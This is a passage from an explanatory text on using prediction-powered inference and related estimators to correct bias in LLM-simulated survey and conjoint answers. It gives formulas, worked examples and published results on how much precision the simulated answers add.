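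The estimate is unbiased because the company chose the 100 customers at random. Let H be the true average WTP of all customers and S the average the model would give for all of them. Across all the samples the company could have drawn, the simulated average is S in both groups, and the human average is H:

expected corrected average = S + (H − S) = H

The model's error cancels out, however large it is. If the model had added $50 to every answer, the result would still be $70.00 + ($22.50 − $70.60) = $21.90.

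An unbiased method is right on average over many samples, but the estimate from any single sample can be far from the true value. Hullman and colleagues have found that researchers don't always realize this.

### How much the simulated answers add

The basic estimator removes the model's bias, but it can be less precise than the human answers alone. If simulated answers vary as much as human ones but have a correlation of only 0.2 with them, an estimate that uses 100 people is only as precise as a plain average of about 63 human answers.

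Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this problem in its later versions by giving the simulated answers a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average − λ × (simulated average for the surveyed people − simulated average for everyone)

A weight of 1 gives the basic estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. To find the best weight, let σₕ and σₛ be the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, ρ the correlation between them, and n the number of people surveyed. If the number of simulated cases is unlimited, the simulated average for everyone is a fixed number, and the variance of the estimate is:

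variance = (σₕ² − 2λρσₕσₛ + λ²σₛ²) ÷ n

This is smallest when λ = ρσₕ ÷ σₛ. Putting that weight into the formula gives:

smallest variance = σₕ² × (1 − ρ²) ÷ n

The human answers alone have a variance of σₕ² ÷ n, so adding the model's answers reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation, ρ². A sample of n people combined with the model is as precise as a sample of n ÷ (1 − ρ²) people without it. If the lunch-box answers have standard deviations of $8 for people and $4 for the model, and a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 0.5 × 8 ÷ 4 = 1. The estimate of $21.90 therefore already uses the best weight, and its standard error is about 70 cents, compared with 80 cents for the human answers alone.

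The table shows how many people's work 100 people do with the best weight:

| Correlation | 100 other simulated cases | 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 102 | 104 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 147 | 239 | 278 |

At the correlations common in practice, simulating more than about ten times as many cases as there are people in the human sample helps little. Asking the same persona repeatedly helps even less, since repeated answers contain little new information.

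The model needs to rank people correctly by how much they would pay. If it does, it doesn't matter that its answers are too close together, because a larger λ scales up the differences. But if a model answers $20 for everybody, its average is the same in both groups, so the term in brackets is zero and the estimate is simply the human average. Qwen gave the same museum price for all 409 personas, so its answers would have added nothing to a human survey.

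Simulated respondents are weakest at predicting individual people's answers, so adding them to a human sample usually improves precision only slightly. With the average correlation of 0.197 in the digital-twin study by Peng and colleagues, 100 people plus simulated answers would give an estimate as precise as 104 people alone. With GPT-5.4's correlation of up to 0.36 with people's choices between life stories, the estimate would be as precise as one from up to about 115 people.

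People's own inconsistency also limits the gain. Their repeated choices of life stories had a correlation of 0.49, which is the share of the variation that comes from lasting preferences. For questions like these, even a model that predicted those preferences perfectly would have a squared correlation of only 0.49 with people's answers on any one day. Combining it with a sample of 100 people would then give an estimate about as precise as one from 196 people alone.

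### Small savings in surveys and experiments

David Broska, who co-wrote the paper by Hullman and colleagues, developed the mixed subjects design with Michael Howes and Austin van Loon. It applies prediction-powered inference to planning studies. Researchers can use it to find the mix of human and simulated answers that gives the required precision for a given budget.

One test of this correction combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 percent. Suppose each human decision costs $3 and each simulated one costs a cent. The model must also predict the 10,000 human decisions, so the combined study needs 110,000 predictions and costs $31,100. Collecting 11,275 human decisions would cost $33,825, so using the model saves about 8 percent.

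Krsteski and colleagues got a similar result with 100 human answers from two large surveys. The effective sample size rose by up to 14 percent, equivalent to adding 14 people, who would cost $42 at the same price. For a survey that small, most companies would do better to recruit a few more people. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough people to measure the model's bias would be just as happy without the model. They see more use for correction in studies where each participant is expensive or the effects are small, such as studies of health interventions.

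The same method works for experiments. To compare two lids, the company can correct the average for each lid separately and then take the difference. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* derives several such estimators and shows that they are unbiased even in small samples. Free software from *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) includes seven estimators and calculates how to divide a budget between people and predictions.

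### Correcting a regression

A regression coefficient needs its own correction. Ludwig and colleagues first run the regression on the model's answers. Then, for the cases with human answers, they run the same regression on the model's errors and subtract the result. In the example with parents, the simulated difference between parents and everyone else is $4. The model's answers are $1 too high for parents and $1 too low for everyone else, which inflates the difference by $2, so the corrected difference is $2.

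Their main application is labeling text, and they treat simulated respondents as another use of the same approach. In their test, four GPT models sorted descriptions of bills in the US Congress by topic. The researchers examined how each topic was related to facts about the bill, such as its sponsor's party. Trained annotators had already labeled all the bills, so the correct topics were known. In each run, the researchers drew 5,000 bills and used the human labels for only 250. They repeated this 1,000 times for every combination of topic, fact, model and prompt.

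A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95 percent of runs. The table shows how often the intervals did so for the median combination and for one near the bottom, which did better than only 5 percent of the others:

| | Uncorrected, median | Uncorrected, near bottom | Corrected, median | Corrected, near bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
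| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

The correction made the intervals nearly as reliable as they should be, whichever model produced the labels. For every combination, the corrected estimates were also more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Ludwig and colleagues don't give a single figure for the saving. The gain would probably be smaller in consumer research, because shoppers differ from one another and change their minds, while trained readers largely agree on what a bill is about.

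Correction also makes it harder to get a desired result by choosing a favorable model. Changing the model or the prompt greatly changed the size of some uncorrected coefficients and even reversed their direction. After correction, every model and prompt gives an estimate of the same human quantity, so a poor choice mainly makes the estimate less precise.

### Larger savings in conjoint studies

The largest reported savings come from conjoint studies. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) starts with the mistake of simply adding simulated choices to human ones. If 74 percent of people would buy a product and the model predicts 90 percent, a data set with ten simulated answers for every human one gives an estimate of 88.5 percent. Adding more simulated answers moves the estimate closer to the model's 90 percent.

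Their method first uses the human sample to estimate how often people choose each option when the model makes a particular choice. Suppose that when the model picks the leakproof lunch box over the plain one, people pick it 60 percent of the time. Each simulated choice of the leakproof box then counts as 0.6 of a choice for that box and 0.4 for the plain one. These shares can also depend on the price and other features. The researchers then fit the usual choice model to the adjusted answers.

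Wang and colleagues tested their correction method on a July 2020 survey in which 1,971 Americans chose between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines that differed in seven features, such as effectiveness and side effects. They combined between 50 and 200 human choices with 1,000 simulated choices from various GPT models. The method needed 24.9 to 79.8 percent less human data to reach the same accuracy, while simply adding the simulated choices to the human ones saved nothing. The method also did better in a second test, on choices between sports cars. They say it does about as well as prediction-powered inference when products have few features and better when products have many.

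These savings are surprisingly large. By the formula for an average, a saving of 24.9 percent requires a correlation of 0.50 between simulated and human answers, and a saving of 79.8 percent requires 0.89. A model with no information about the individual is very unlikely to reach 0.89.

The small samples probably explain much of the difference. With five choices per person, 50 choices come from only ten people, and estimates of every feature's value from so few choices are very imprecise. Even rough knowledge that people prefer effective vaccines therefore helps a lot. A company with thousands of human choices should expect to save less.

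The method also assumes more than the basic estimator does, because the researcher has to choose a formula that links human choices to simulated ones. If that formula is badly wrong, the results can be too. Wang and colleagues also left people who chose neither vaccine out of their test, because many chat models wouldn't give that answer. This limits the test's relevance to consumer research, since a company usually needs to know who would buy nothing.

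*Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) corrects simulated conjoint choices in much the same way. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (Lu and Wang, 2026) instead uses the simulated answers as another predictor of human answers, without assuming the form of the relationship in advance. In a conjoint study, this halved the error and reduced the number of human answers needed by over 75 percent. These figures describe the same gain, because halving the error normally requires four times as many people. Mengxin Wang co-wrote both this paper and the vaccine study, so the two results are not fully independent.

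### What the correction requires

The people surveyed must come from the population the company wants to know about. Suppose the company recruits the 100 customers from its loyalty club, whose members would pay $3 more than other customers with the same profile. If the personas don't mention membership, the measured gap and the corrected average are both $3 too large. If the personas do mention it and the model correctly adds $3 to its answers, the gap stays correct.

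When the company knows how likely each customer was to be in the sample, it can use weights to correct the imbalance. When it doesn't know, it can use a method from Guerdan and colleagues that works if either the weights or the predictions of human answers are right. The personas must represent the same population too, so the company should base them on a random sample of real customers instead of having a model invent them.

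The human answers used for the correction must be new to the model. Suppose it has memorized the answers of the 100 customers but not those of the other 5,000. Its answers for the 100 are then perfect, so the measured gap is zero and the correction leaves the $20.00 average unchanged. The same can happen when a company fine-tunes a model on its survey and then uses the same respondents to correct it. The company should use different respondents for training and correction.

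The model version, prompt and settings also have to be the same for both groups of customers. If the developer updates the model after it has answered for the 100, the gap measured on the old version may not apply to the 5,000 answers from the new one.

Correcting one quantity doesn't validate any other. The corrected average of $21.90 doesn't show whether the simulated effect of income is right, or what people would pay for a water bottle. As Huang and Lee found with their prompts, individual predictions can improve while the overall distribution gets worse.

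The company can correct several quantities with the same 100 people, but the gain may differ. To estimate how many customers would pay at least $30, it can code every answer as yes or no and apply the same formula. If the model never names a price above $25, all its answers are coded as no and have no correlation with the human answers. The simulation then improves the estimate of the average but not of demand at $30, which the company has to estimate from the 100 people alone.
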